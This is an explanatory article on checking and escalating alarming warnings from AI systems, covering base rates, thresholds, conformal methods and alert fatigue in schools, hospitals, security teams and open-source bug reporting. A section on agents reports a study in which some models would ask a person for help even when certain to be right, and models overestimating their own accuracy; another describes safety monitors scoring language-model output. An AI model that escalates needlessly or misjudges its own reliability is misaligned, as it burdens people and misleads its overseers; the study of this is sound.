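# Verifying and escalating alarming warnings from AI systems

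## What an AI-generated warning is and the steps it passes through

An AI-generated warning, or alert, is a message from an AI system that something may be wrong. It might say that someone on a school camera is holding a gun, that a patient is becoming dangerously ill, or that a program contains a flaw an intruder could use. The system infers the danger from data, and somebody then has to check whether the inference is right, often quickly and with less information than they would want. Radar operators and nurses faced the same problem decades before AI. AI has extended this problem to places nobody used to watch, because software can monitor thousands of cameras at once or read a large program overnight.

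Most of these warnings take one of three forms. The first is a detector's alarm about something happening now. For example, software that examines a school's camera footage raises an alert when it picks out the shape of a gun, and a guard gets the picture to judge. The second is a risk score, such as a hospital model's estimate of a patient's chance of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs and can kill. The model calculates the score from the patient's pulse, temperature and blood tests, and a nurse gets the number. The third is a written finding. For example, a language model, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, reports that a particular function in a program lets an attacker overwrite memory, and a programmer may get several pages of technical argument.

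### True alerts, false alarms and silence

An alert can be right or wrong, and so can the absence of one, which makes four possible outcomes. A true alert points to a real danger. A false alarm is an alert raised when there is no danger. In December 2025, a weapon detector at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, mistook a student's clarinet for a gun and set off a lockdown, according to the OECD's *AI Weapon Detector Triggers False Lockdown at Florida School* (2025). A missed warning is a real danger for which the system raised no alert, or raised one that people dismissed. The difference matters because a better detector doesn't help if people dismiss its alerts. At Antioch High School in Nashville, the software raised no alert in January 2025 when a student brought in a gun and killed a girl, according to GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville* (2025). A correct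 silence means the system raises no alert because there is no danger.

The table follows an invented detector through 100,000 cases, 100 of them dangerous.

| | Real danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 true alerts | 999 false alarms | 1,089 |
| Silence | 10 missed warnings | 98,901 correct silences | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The base rate is how often the danger occurs among all the cases the system examines, in this example 0.1%. Sensitivity is the share of real dangers that trigger an alert, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of harmless cases that trigger no alert, here 98,901 of 99,900, or 99%. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are true, here 90 of 1,089, or about 8%. About eleven of every twelve alerts are therefore false alarms, even though the detector is right in 99% of all cases.

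Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, matters to the people who receive them, and it depends heavily on the base rate. When one case in 100 is dangerous, nearly half of the same detector's alerts are correct, but when one case in 10,000 is dangerous, fewer than one alert in 100 is. Baltimore County runs gun detection on more than 7,000 school cameras, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun*, and almost everything those cameras film is harmless. A school may therefore see mostly false alarms even when the vendor's claims of high sensitivity and specificity are accurate.

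The positive predictive value of AI-generated warnings, meaning the share that prove real, varies widely. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a data-transfer program with billions of installations, and almost every security report the project now receives involves AI. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg put the share that prove to be vulnerabilities, or flaws an attacker could exploit, at 15 to 16%. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from the AI company Anthropic on its search for flaws in important software, gives a far higher figure. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 findings in open-source code that the model Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. They judged 90.6% of them real, and 62.4% both real and that serious. Anthropic calls the 90.6% a true-positive rate, but it is a positive predictive value. Statisticians normally use "true-positive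 rate" for sensitivity, which here would be the share of all existing flaws that the model finds. Nobody can calculate that share because nobody knows how many flaws the software contains.

The 16% and 91% figures differ partly because curl's covers reports from anyone using any tool, while Anthropic's covers only the top-rated findings of one strong model. Some of the gap is probably also because years of audits have left curl with fewer flaws to find. And a report can describe a real bug that poses no security risk. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), from a security company sceptical of Anthropic's claims, provides a small test of whether the higher figure holds elsewhere. Of 34 reports that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl without human review, the maintainers decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity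 vulnerabilities and had yet to judge nine. This is only one program, and an unusually well-inspected one, but anyone planning to rely on a 90% figure should first check how it was obtained.

### The path of an alert

An organization that takes alerts seriously puts them through roughly seven steps, though under pressure it may merge some or skip them.

1. The threshold is the score or level of evidence above which the system raises an alert. A low threshold buries people in false alarms, and a high one lets real dangers pass in silence.
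2. At the first check, a person or a second program removes duplicates and obvious errors and sorts the rest by urgency, which is called triage. A hurried check can discard the true alert along with the junk.
3. In human review, somebody with the right knowledge carries out verification, that is, compares the alert with further evidence. Reviewers may follow the machine in place of their own check (automation bias), respond more slowly or weakly because alerts are so many (alert fatigue), or stop responding after earlier false alarms (the cry-wolf effect).
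4. Escalation passes the alert to people with more authority or with the power to act; when they are outside the organization, usually the police, it is a referral. Doubts can drop out on the way, so that a "possible gun" arrives as a gun.
5. In the response, police, doctors or programmers act on the alert. They can act too late, or with more force than the evidence supports.
6. Cancellation tells everyone who received a false alarm that it was false. It may not reach the people already responding, as when police in Baltimore County handcuffed a student over a bag of chips after school safety officials, Campus Safety reported, had determined that there was no weapon.
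7. In the later review, the organization compares its alerts, and its silences, with what really happened. If it looks only at the alerts it acted on, it will never learn about the true ones it dismissed.

Software flaws offer the best view of this path, because companies have published counts along the way. Anthropic's reviewers first reproduce a finding by making the program fail in the way the model described. They then reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a report for the maintainers, who are often volunteers. By May 2026 the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source projects. Anthropic estimated that it had disclosed 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates five months later, of which people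 had reviewed about 6,000. In early November VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public ledger, with 217 marked as fixed. The 217 is probably too low, since some maintainers patch without public notice and VulnCheck itself traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic. Even if the true number were several times higher, most findings would still be waiting for someone to review, report or patch them.

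One of two opposite ways to deal with such a queue is to check more before sending anything. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects. A Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub staff removed duplicates, and seven researchers verified the remaining findings by hand and worked out fixes, spending about two days on each project, according to *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. By November 15 the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99. These were well-known projects with funding for security work, so the rate may not hold elsewhere.

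The other way is to skip the human review and let the recipient do the checking. Anthropic's scanning service sends the model's reports straight to projects that ask for them. Its *OSS Scanner* page recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. This is sensible because the maintainers have to verify the reports themselves, which is no less work than it was for the reviewers.

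### How AI warnings differ from older alarms

The most obvious difference is the number of reports. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that a popular open-source project used to receive two or three bug reports a week, and some now receive hundreds at once. Robinson spoke of two to eight hours of a maintainer's time. If each report takes that long, a batch of 100 would take one person between five and twenty working weeks. Producing the alerts costs little by comparison. Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and yielded 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time for each, reading them would have cost $128,000. Contrast Security sells security tools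 and has a stake in the comparison, but the gap between the two costs fits what maintainers describe. Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead security for the programming language Go, reached the same conclusion in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), writing that possible flaws are now easy to find and that the judgement to tell which are real is scarce.

AI-generated warnings also differ from other warnings in their fluent prose. A siren carries no argument, and bad writing used to be a sign that a stranger's tip was unreliable. Language models have removed that clue. In 2025 curl received confident, courteous reports about functions that did not exist, complete with an invented crash and debugging session. Such reports have since become rare at curl, and the typical report is now technically competent. Stenberg describes current reports as "Polished, professional, often wrong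 about security" and finds that better reports take longer to assess, from hours to days each.

The reasons behind an AI warning are also hard to inspect. Most people know that smoke, steam and burnt toast can set off a smoke detector. But a neural network that labels an object as a gun calculates its score using millions of numerical weights, and the guard looking at the screen cannot tell which feature triggered the alert. A language model gives reasons in plain words, but the same system generates those reasons, and they may not describe how it reached its finding. If the warning is about a software flaw, a reviewer can check it without relying on the explanation by running the attack and seeing whether the program breaks. A prediction that a patient will deteriorate cannot be tested this way, so the doctor has to gather new evidence at the bedside.

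Finally, different AI systems may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Picking at random among the three wrong options would produce a match 33% of the time. Matches were more common between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. This suggests that making models more accurate will not solve the problem by itself.

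Later studies also found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 means the errors rise and fall exactly together. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

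None of these studies covered gun detectors, sepsis scores or flaw reports, so we can only guess how well their numbers apply there. The practical concern remains that three strangers who send a maintainer the same report may all have got it from the same model.

### How much time there is

How carefully people can take the seven steps depends on how soon the harm could occur. A ballistic missile from another continent lands in about half an hour, and leaders need part of that time to decide, so only minutes remain to check the alarm. There may be even less time to check a warning about a gun in a school.

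UMEM Educational Pearls, a series of teaching notes from the University of Maryland, summarizes when to give antibiotics under the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026). Doctors should give them within one hour of recognizing probable or definite sepsis, or possible septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, they should investigate for a limited time and give antibiotics within three hours if infection still seems likely. The guidelines allow less time for checking when the evidence of sepsis is stronger or the patient is sicker, although the evidence for these time limits is of very low certainty.

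People usually have days or weeks to respond to a warning about a software flaw, which is less time than they used to have. By long convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the maintainers 90 days before making it public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens this to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made on or after January 1, 2027. The limit stays at seven days for flaws that attackers are already using. Anthropic says the 90-day window was based on the assumption that nobody else would find the same flaw in the meantime, but other models increasingly do. Valsorda similarly notes that attackers can ask their own models, but adds that they probably have the same trouble telling real flaws from false ones.

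Thirty days is a tight deadline. In May 2026 Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, not counting those still unpatched. That would leave a maintainer about two more weeks to read the report, verify it and deal with whatever else had arrived. Some maintainers had already asked the company to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic says it will agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch. The new deadlines do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed.

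## Setting the threshold for an alarm

Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before anyone acts. A school might lock its doors at any score above 0.5, or only above 0.9. The right threshold depends on how likely a danger is at that score and on how much harm a false alarm or a missed danger would do.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the cost of a missed warning, which here means a real danger that nobody acted on. Acting costs F whenever there turns out to be no danger, so on average it costs (1 − p) × F. Doing nothing costs M whenever the danger is real, or p × M on average. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

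p > F / (F + M)

Doctors use the same rule to decide on treatment. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a patient who may have cancer. If missing the cancer would do four times as much harm as an unnecessary invasive procedure, the patient should have the procedure once the risk of cancer passes 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%.

The rule assumes that acting averts all of the harm. If it averts only half, M halves, and the threshold in the cancer example rises to 1 / (1 + 2), or 33%. An action that averts nothing is never worth taking, however likely the danger. The rule also defines M as the harm averted minus whatever is lost by acting. If M is instead the whole harm, and acting loses F even when the danger is real, the threshold becomes F / M, which is 25% in the cancer example. When M is hundreds of times larger than F, the two versions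 give almost the same threshold.

### Sensitivity against false alarms

Detectors raise false alarms and miss real dangers because harmless and dangerous cases can look alike. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease usually accompanied by high eye pressure. In the example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Lowering the threshold from 30 to 20 catches more disease but gives more healthy people a false alarm. Only a test with less overlap between the two groups can reduce both kinds of mistake.

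A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert (100% minus specificity). At the bottom left, the threshold is so strict that the detector never raises an alert, and at the top right it always does. A detector that is no better than chance has a straight diagonal curve between those corners, while a good detector's curve bows towards the top left. The area under the curve measures accuracy. An area of 0.75 means that if you pick one dangerous case and one harmless case at random, the dangerous one has the higher score 75% of the time.

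Two people can be equally accurate and still use very different thresholds. Swets and colleagues give the example of radiologists reading mammograms (breast X-rays). If radiologists order more tests whenever the probability of cancer is above 5%, they might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 women without cancer. At a threshold of 2%, they might catch 95 and alarm 50.

To find the best point on the curve, Swets and colleagues use a formula from 1950s research on detecting electronic signals. The slope of the curve is how much sensitivity rises for each small rise in the false-alarm rate. At the best threshold:

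slope = (harmless cases / dangerous cases) × (F / M)

In the full version, F and M also include the benefit a correct decision would have brought. The formula is the cost rule with the base rate written out. If the danger is rare, the best slope is steep, which puts the threshold at the strict end of the curve, at the bottom left. The best slope is shallow and the threshold loose if a miss would do great harm.

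A missed crack in an aircraft wing could kill passengers, while a false alarm only grounds a plane, which favours a loose threshold. But cracks are so rare that a loose threshold would ground an unworkable number of planes. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians inspected them with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents, another way of imaging flaws in metal. The technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Skill also varied a great deal between bases, but Swets and colleagues conclude that nobody had control over the thresholds.

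### Rare dangers

Bayes' formula gives the positive predictive value:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator is true alerts and the denominator is all alerts, both as shares of the cases examined. Suppose a company's software scans ten million chatbot conversations, 20 of which contain a real threat of violence. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, the software flags 18 of the 20 threats and 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 10,000. So 18 of about 10,018 alerts are true, or 0.18%.

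Suppose a missed threat does 1,000 units of harm, a human review does 1, and a police visit to an innocent person does 50. A review is worthwhile if the probability of a real threat is above 1 / 1,001, or about 0.1%, so the company should have someone read the flagged conversations. A police visit is worthwhile only above 50 / 1,050, or 4.8%, so sending the police to every flagged user would be badly wrong. Each action needs its own threshold, and a company such as OpenAI needs a much higher one for referring a user to the police than for reading the conversation. To raise the probability from 0.18% to 4.8%, a second check would have to multiply the odds of a real threat by about 28.

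Even the reviews might not be worth their cost. Reading 10,000 harmless conversations costs 10,000, and averting all 18 flagged threats saves 18,000. But reviewers will misjudge some threats, and the police will fail to prevent some attacks. If the reviews avert less than about 56% of the harm, they cost more than they save. The 0.18% chance that a flagged conversation contains a threat is also an average. A conversation that barely passes the threshold is less likely to contain a threat than one with a top score, so the company should stop reading at the score where the probability drops below 0.1%.

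Higher sensitivity would hardly change this. If the software caught all 20 threats, 0.20% of its alerts would be true. Cutting the false alarms to a tenth instead would raise the figure to 1.8%. The company would have to reduce false alarms to 360 in ten million conversations before police visits based on an alert alone made sense.

Car makers have the same difficulty with crash warnings. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, showed mathematically that even a highly sensitive system that rarely goes off when there is no danger would give mostly false warnings, because collisions are so rare. They didn't test this on drivers but noted that drivers dislike false warnings from other devices.

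Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned the cost rule into a test of whether a detector is worth using at all. They start from the lowest risk at which a patient would choose treatment, because that figure reflects how the patient weighs a missed disease against a needless treatment. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* gives the formula for what they call net benefit:

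net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × w

Here w is the odds at the threshold, p / (1 − p), which equals F / M. Vickers and Elkin plot the net benefit over a range of thresholds and compare it with the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating nobody.

In the invented example, w is 0.001 for reviews, so the 10,000 false alarms count as 10. Subtracting 10 from the 18 threats found leaves a net benefit of 8 per ten million conversations, which is as good as finding eight threats with no false alarms. Reading no conversations has a net benefit of zero, and reading all ten million has a net benefit of about −9,980. For police visits, w is 0.05, so the false alarms count as 500 and the net benefit is −482, which means the company would do better to switch the software off than to send the police after every alert.

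### Limiting the share of missed dangers

The cost rule needs probabilities, and for rare dangers these may be little more than guesses. The conformal method uses ranks instead. Say a detector has scored 19 past fires, and the owner sets the threshold at the lowest score. If the next fire resembles the earlier ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the resulting 20, and the system misses it only if it ranks lowest. The chance of that is at most one in 20, or 5%. With n past events the chance is at most 1 / (n + 1), so keeping it to 1% takes 99 events. If the owner has more events than the minimum, the threshold can be higher. With 199 fires, for example, the owner could use the tenth-lowest score and still keep the chance of a miss to 5%.

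Conformal thresholds limit misses but not false alarms. Sandireddy tested them on two detectors and 4,306 images in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026). At a fixed threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4%. Conformal thresholds with a target miss rate of 5% kept both detectors to that target on average, with false alarms on 1.2% to 3.0% of harmless images. With a 1% target, the false alarm rate rose to between 6.7% and 21.9%, partly because the detectors gave some real fires a score of zero.

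At the target miss rate of 5%, a camera taking one picture a minute would raise between 17 and 43 false alarms a day if its pictures were like the harmless ones in the test. The camera's pictures would probably be easier to classify, since many of the harmless test images show things that look like fire. The 5% is also an average over all kinds of fire. The detectors missed more than 8% of the images with smoke alone, and faint smoke is often the first sign of a fire.

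The method's weak point is its assumption that the next event resembles the past ones, which statisticians call exchangeability. Moving the camera or a change in the weather could break this assumption. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) applied the method to driver warnings and robots in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, and they add that misses may come in clusters. This hardly matters to one driver, who will probably never have more than one collision, but a company with a large fleet could have several failures at once. However, they found that the misses were not strongly linked in two sets of real driving data.

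The method cannot set a threshold from past disasters if none have happened, because there is no lowest score to use. The only way to be sure of staying within the limit on misses is then to sound the alarm almost all the time. Luo and colleagues proved this for any system that uses only the ranking of the scores. If such a system guarantees a miss rate of at most ε after n past events, it must raise false alarms on at least 1 − (n + 1) × ε of harmless cases. For a 5% miss rate, this means at least half of harmless cases after nine events, and at least 95% after none. The researchers suspect that the same holds for other systems. An organization can still limit its false alarms by applying the method to harmless cases, which are plentiful, but it won't know how many disasters the resulting threshold would miss.

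### Where the rule breaks down

A threshold of 4.8% makes sense only if about 4.8% of the cases with that score are real. Scores with this property are called calibrated, and many detectors' scores are not. In Sandireddy's test, the threshold that missed 5% of fires was 0.277 for one detector and 0.420 for the other.

Language models tend to give round numbers, which makes a threshold harder to set. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, how likely each of several thousand emails was to be phishing. Claude used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10, which left few places to put a threshold. With Claude, a threshold meant to flag 1% of legitimate emails flagged 4%. For a security team that handles 50,000 emails a day, that would mean about 1,500 extra emails to read. A conformal threshold cut the 4% to 0.8%, but the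 share of phishing and spam caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, the share caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Averaging three GPT-4o answers for each email gave 105 different scores and raised the share caught to 73.2%, so the coarse scores caused part of the drop.

A detector's scores also stop being calibrated when the base rate changes. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of threatening and harmless conversations scores a new conversation at 99%. In the invented example, only one conversation in 500,000 contains a threat, so the true probability would be about 0.02%, which is too low even for a review.

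Similarly, according to Swets and colleagues, manufacturers set the thresholds of HIV tests to suit the screening of donated blood and did not change them when doctors began to test people. Estimated infection rates ran from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. One widely used test detected 92% of infections and gave a false alarm for 5% of uninfected people. By Bayes' formula, about 0.5% of its positive results would be true among the donors and 94% among the clinic visitors. A drug company turned down an offer of software that would have let doctors adjust the threshold to their own patients.

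F and M often fall on different people, and the rule doesn't determine whose costs should count. If the company in the example counted only its own cost of sending a referral, say 1, its threshold would be 0.1%, and it would report all 10,018 users to the police, about 10,000 of them innocent. People who send false bug reports to open-source projects similarly shift the cost onto the maintainers.

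Some harms also have no common unit. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a study of radiotherapy, notes that the gains and losses are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. *Decision curve analysis revisited* adds that the ratio between them varies from one clinician or patient to the next. Working backwards from a proposed action can help. When only 0.18% of alerts are true, sending the police in response to each one makes sense only if missing a threat is at least 556 times as bad as a police visit to an innocent person. People may have a firm opinion about that ratio even if they can't put a value on either harm.

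People need the right information to set an alarm's threshold. *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions* found in experiments that people set poor thresholds whatever they knew about the system. They came closest to the best setting when they knew how likely a fault was after an alert and after silence. Knowing how often the system detected real faults helped less. This suggests that a vendor should tell a school what share of its alerts will be true, and not only the system's sensitivity and specificity.

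Finally, the rule assumes there are enough people to do the work. If the company can review only 1,000 of its 10,018 alerts, reading one conversation means leaving another unread, and that loss becomes part of F. The threshold is then, in practice, the score of the 1,000th-highest alert. *From Sentiment to Signal*, a proposal for AI in intensive care, recommends that staff agree on an alert budget before anyone trains the model. In its made-up 20-bed unit, a model produces 120 scores a day. The staff will accept two alerts a day, so the model may raise an alert on no more than 1.7% of its scores, and they want at least one in three alerts to be useful.

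A budget like this leads to missed cases. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* tested a model that predicts which students will withdraw from a course. When staff could contact only the 10% of students with the highest scores, 83% of the alerts were right, but they covered only 32% of the students who withdrew. Contacting 30% of students would have covered 63% of those who withdrew, but 55% of the alerts would have been right.

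### When an AI agent should ask for help

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, faces the same choice whenever it can either act or pass a decision to a person. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) apply the cost rule to this choice. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/4, or 75%. The researchers gave eight models decisions such as whether a loan application would succeed, along with a hint about how accurate the prediction was likely to be, and worked out the accuracy at which each model would ask for help half the time. This threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini. For two other models it was over 100%, which means they would usually ask even if they were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold.

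The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly, overestimating it in 66% of the comparisons. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average only because it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 points on toxic comments.

Telling a model the costs helped, mainly when it was also allowed to reason. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 65% of the time at first and 87% with both. After training on worked examples, a small Qwen model reached 100%, even on an unfamiliar type of decision. But it had learned to take the accuracy figure from the hint and calculate from that. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint, the model made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%. A deployed agent will rarely have such a figure, so the 100% is probably a poor guide to its behavior.

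*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a medical agent ask for help when its chance of success is below 90%, and a summarizing agent when its chance is below 50%. By the same cost rule, the 90% threshold implies that a medical error is only ten times as bad as interrupting a doctor, which is far too low for many medical errors. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask at the right times. Its score gives equal weight to the share of an agent's questions that are useful and the share of obstacles it asks about, so a high score doesn't show that the agent suits a job where failing to ask is much worse than asking needlessly, or the reverse.

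The person or model that receives the question can be wrong too. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) accounts for this in its rule for a small model that can hand over to a stronger one. Once the small model has finished its work, it should hand over if its chance of being right is below a threshold. To get the threshold, divide the loss from handing over by the loss from an error, and subtract the result from the stronger model's chance of being right. If the stronger model is right 90% of the time and handing over is a tenth as bad as an error, the threshold is 80%. Shaikh also proves a limit on the extra loss when a model misjudges its own chances, and concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule for handing over. The trial on real models was small, with two coding models, and confirmed two of three predictions.

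A separate monitor can raise the alarm instead. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors that score a language model's output as it appears and raise an alert when the score passes a fixed threshold. With a threshold set by the conformal method or a related, stricter method, these simple monitors did about as well as more complicated ones and caught problems earlier. The quality of the score mattered far more than the complexity of the design. With false alarms allowed on about 30% of correct mathematical solutions, monitoring based on a specialized checking model's scores caught over 90% of faulty solutions, while monitoring based on the writing model's own confidence caught about half.

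*CORA* (2026) applies the conformal method to agents that operate mobile phones, and offers a setting meant to limit harmful actions to 1% of those an agent takes on its own. But the formula limits them to 1% of all the actions the agent proposes, including those it holds back. If the agent holds back half, up to 2% of the actions it carries out could be harmful. And if fewer than 1% of its proposals are harmful, the agent can carry out all its proposals and still meet the target.

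## Too many alerts: fatigue and the cry-wolf effect

People often respond more slowly and less consistently as alerts accumulate, although the rules for setting a threshold assume that they treat the hundredth alert of a shift like the first. This happens for two reasons. One is overload, when there are more alerts than people can attend to. A guard who gets forty alerts in an hour and has time to check twenty will leave half unchecked, even if any of the forty could be real. The other is learned distrust, or the cry-wolf effect. A guard who gets only two alerts a week, but has seen thirty in a row triggered by umbrellas, may not check the thirty-first.

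Adding a second guard would relieve the overload, but the guards would still distrust the alerts. A detector that raised just as many alerts, most of them true, would fix the distrust without reducing the guard's workload. Many studies of "alert fatigue" measure only how often people ignore alerts, which could result from either overload or distrust.

### Hospitals

The most detailed count of hospital alarms is *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), which covers five intensive care units in San Francisco. The researchers recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from the bedside monitors of 461 patients over 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or about 187 per occupied bed per day. Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false.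 One patient with unusually weak heart signals set off 5,725 of these alarms, but at least 79% of the rest were also false.

Even the true alarms seldom called for treatment. Ventricular tachycardia is a fast heart rhythm that can kill, but guidelines advise drug treatment only if it lasts at least 30 seconds. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, 12 of the 168 true alarms for it were for episodes that lasted that long. The 12 came from six patients, five of whom died. Staff could have prevented some of the alarms. One patient's heart rate hovered between 130 and 135 with the alarm limit set at 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

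Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure how staff responded. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, timed responses at three Swedish hospitals, which had 396,011 alarms in two months. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. The researchers estimated that another 100 alarms an hour would delay confirmation by less than a second for high-severity alarms and about 21 seconds for low-severity ones. This looks like overloaded staff putting the most serious alarms first, but busy hours also bring more patients, so the alarms may not be causing the delay. Some staff also described distrusting the alarms. One nurse said that after hearing an alarm so many times for nothing, you assume the next one is nothing.

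Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate the mechanisms behind alert fatigue. They used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York, whose software reminded them about care such as vaccines and tests. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. They were also 10% less likely to accept reminders for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. If people simply grow numb to a familiar message, the response to six newly introduced reminders should have faded over the months, but it did not.

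The researchers interpreted this as support for overload. That is probably right for the number of reminders per visit, but the effect of repeated reminders could equally reflect distrust, since a clinician who has dismissed a reminder once has reason to think it useless the next time. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more reminders, which is evidence against overload. The study compared clinicians without changing anyone's alerts, so differences between their patients could explain some of these results.

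Clinicians can also lose trust in alerts without feeling tired of them. A participant in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue from the hospital's alerts, because they were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them. In a survey that measured only fatigue, this answer would look like a good result even though staff had stopped relying on the alerts.

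### Security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organization's computer networks for intruders. Its analysts get thousands of alerts a day and investigate the ones that look serious. In 2013, a new $1.6 million detection system at the American retailer Target spotted attackers' software on the company's network. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, report that Target's team in Bangalore noticed the alert and escalated it to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could have deleted the software automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Most security teams do the same, because they don't trust the alerts enough to let a program act on them.

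Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security workers and interviewed 21. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. The 99% false-alarm rate in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate. The interviews suggest that most of those alerts were what analysts call benign triggers, where a rule matches what it was written to match but the activity is legitimate. One customer sold a kind of folding table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack because the order contained the words "drop table", which is also a command for deleting data. A more accurate detector of that command would still have raised the alarm, so somebody would have to tell the system what the company sells to prevent it.

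Some of the excess alerts come from firms that monitor other companies' networks. These firms fear fines and embarrassment if they miss something, so their analysts pass on anything suspicious and leave the customer to sort it out. However, Alahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues in which security staff did not consider false alarms a major issue. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, because an analyst who sees benign triggers as a sign that the tool is working won't count them as false alarms.

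A company might want an AI model to do this sorting, but the model would need good examples to learn from. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees classified 83% correctly but rarely gave a correct reason. The sample is small, but a model trained on such verdicts would have few sound explanations to learn from, and about one in six of its labels would be wrong.

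### The cry-wolf effect in the laboratory

Psychologists can isolate distrust by controlling how many alarms are false. In experiments for the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, Shlomo Breznitz of the University of Haifa threatened volunteers with painful shocks and then cancelled them, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. Each false alarm made the next warning less credible.

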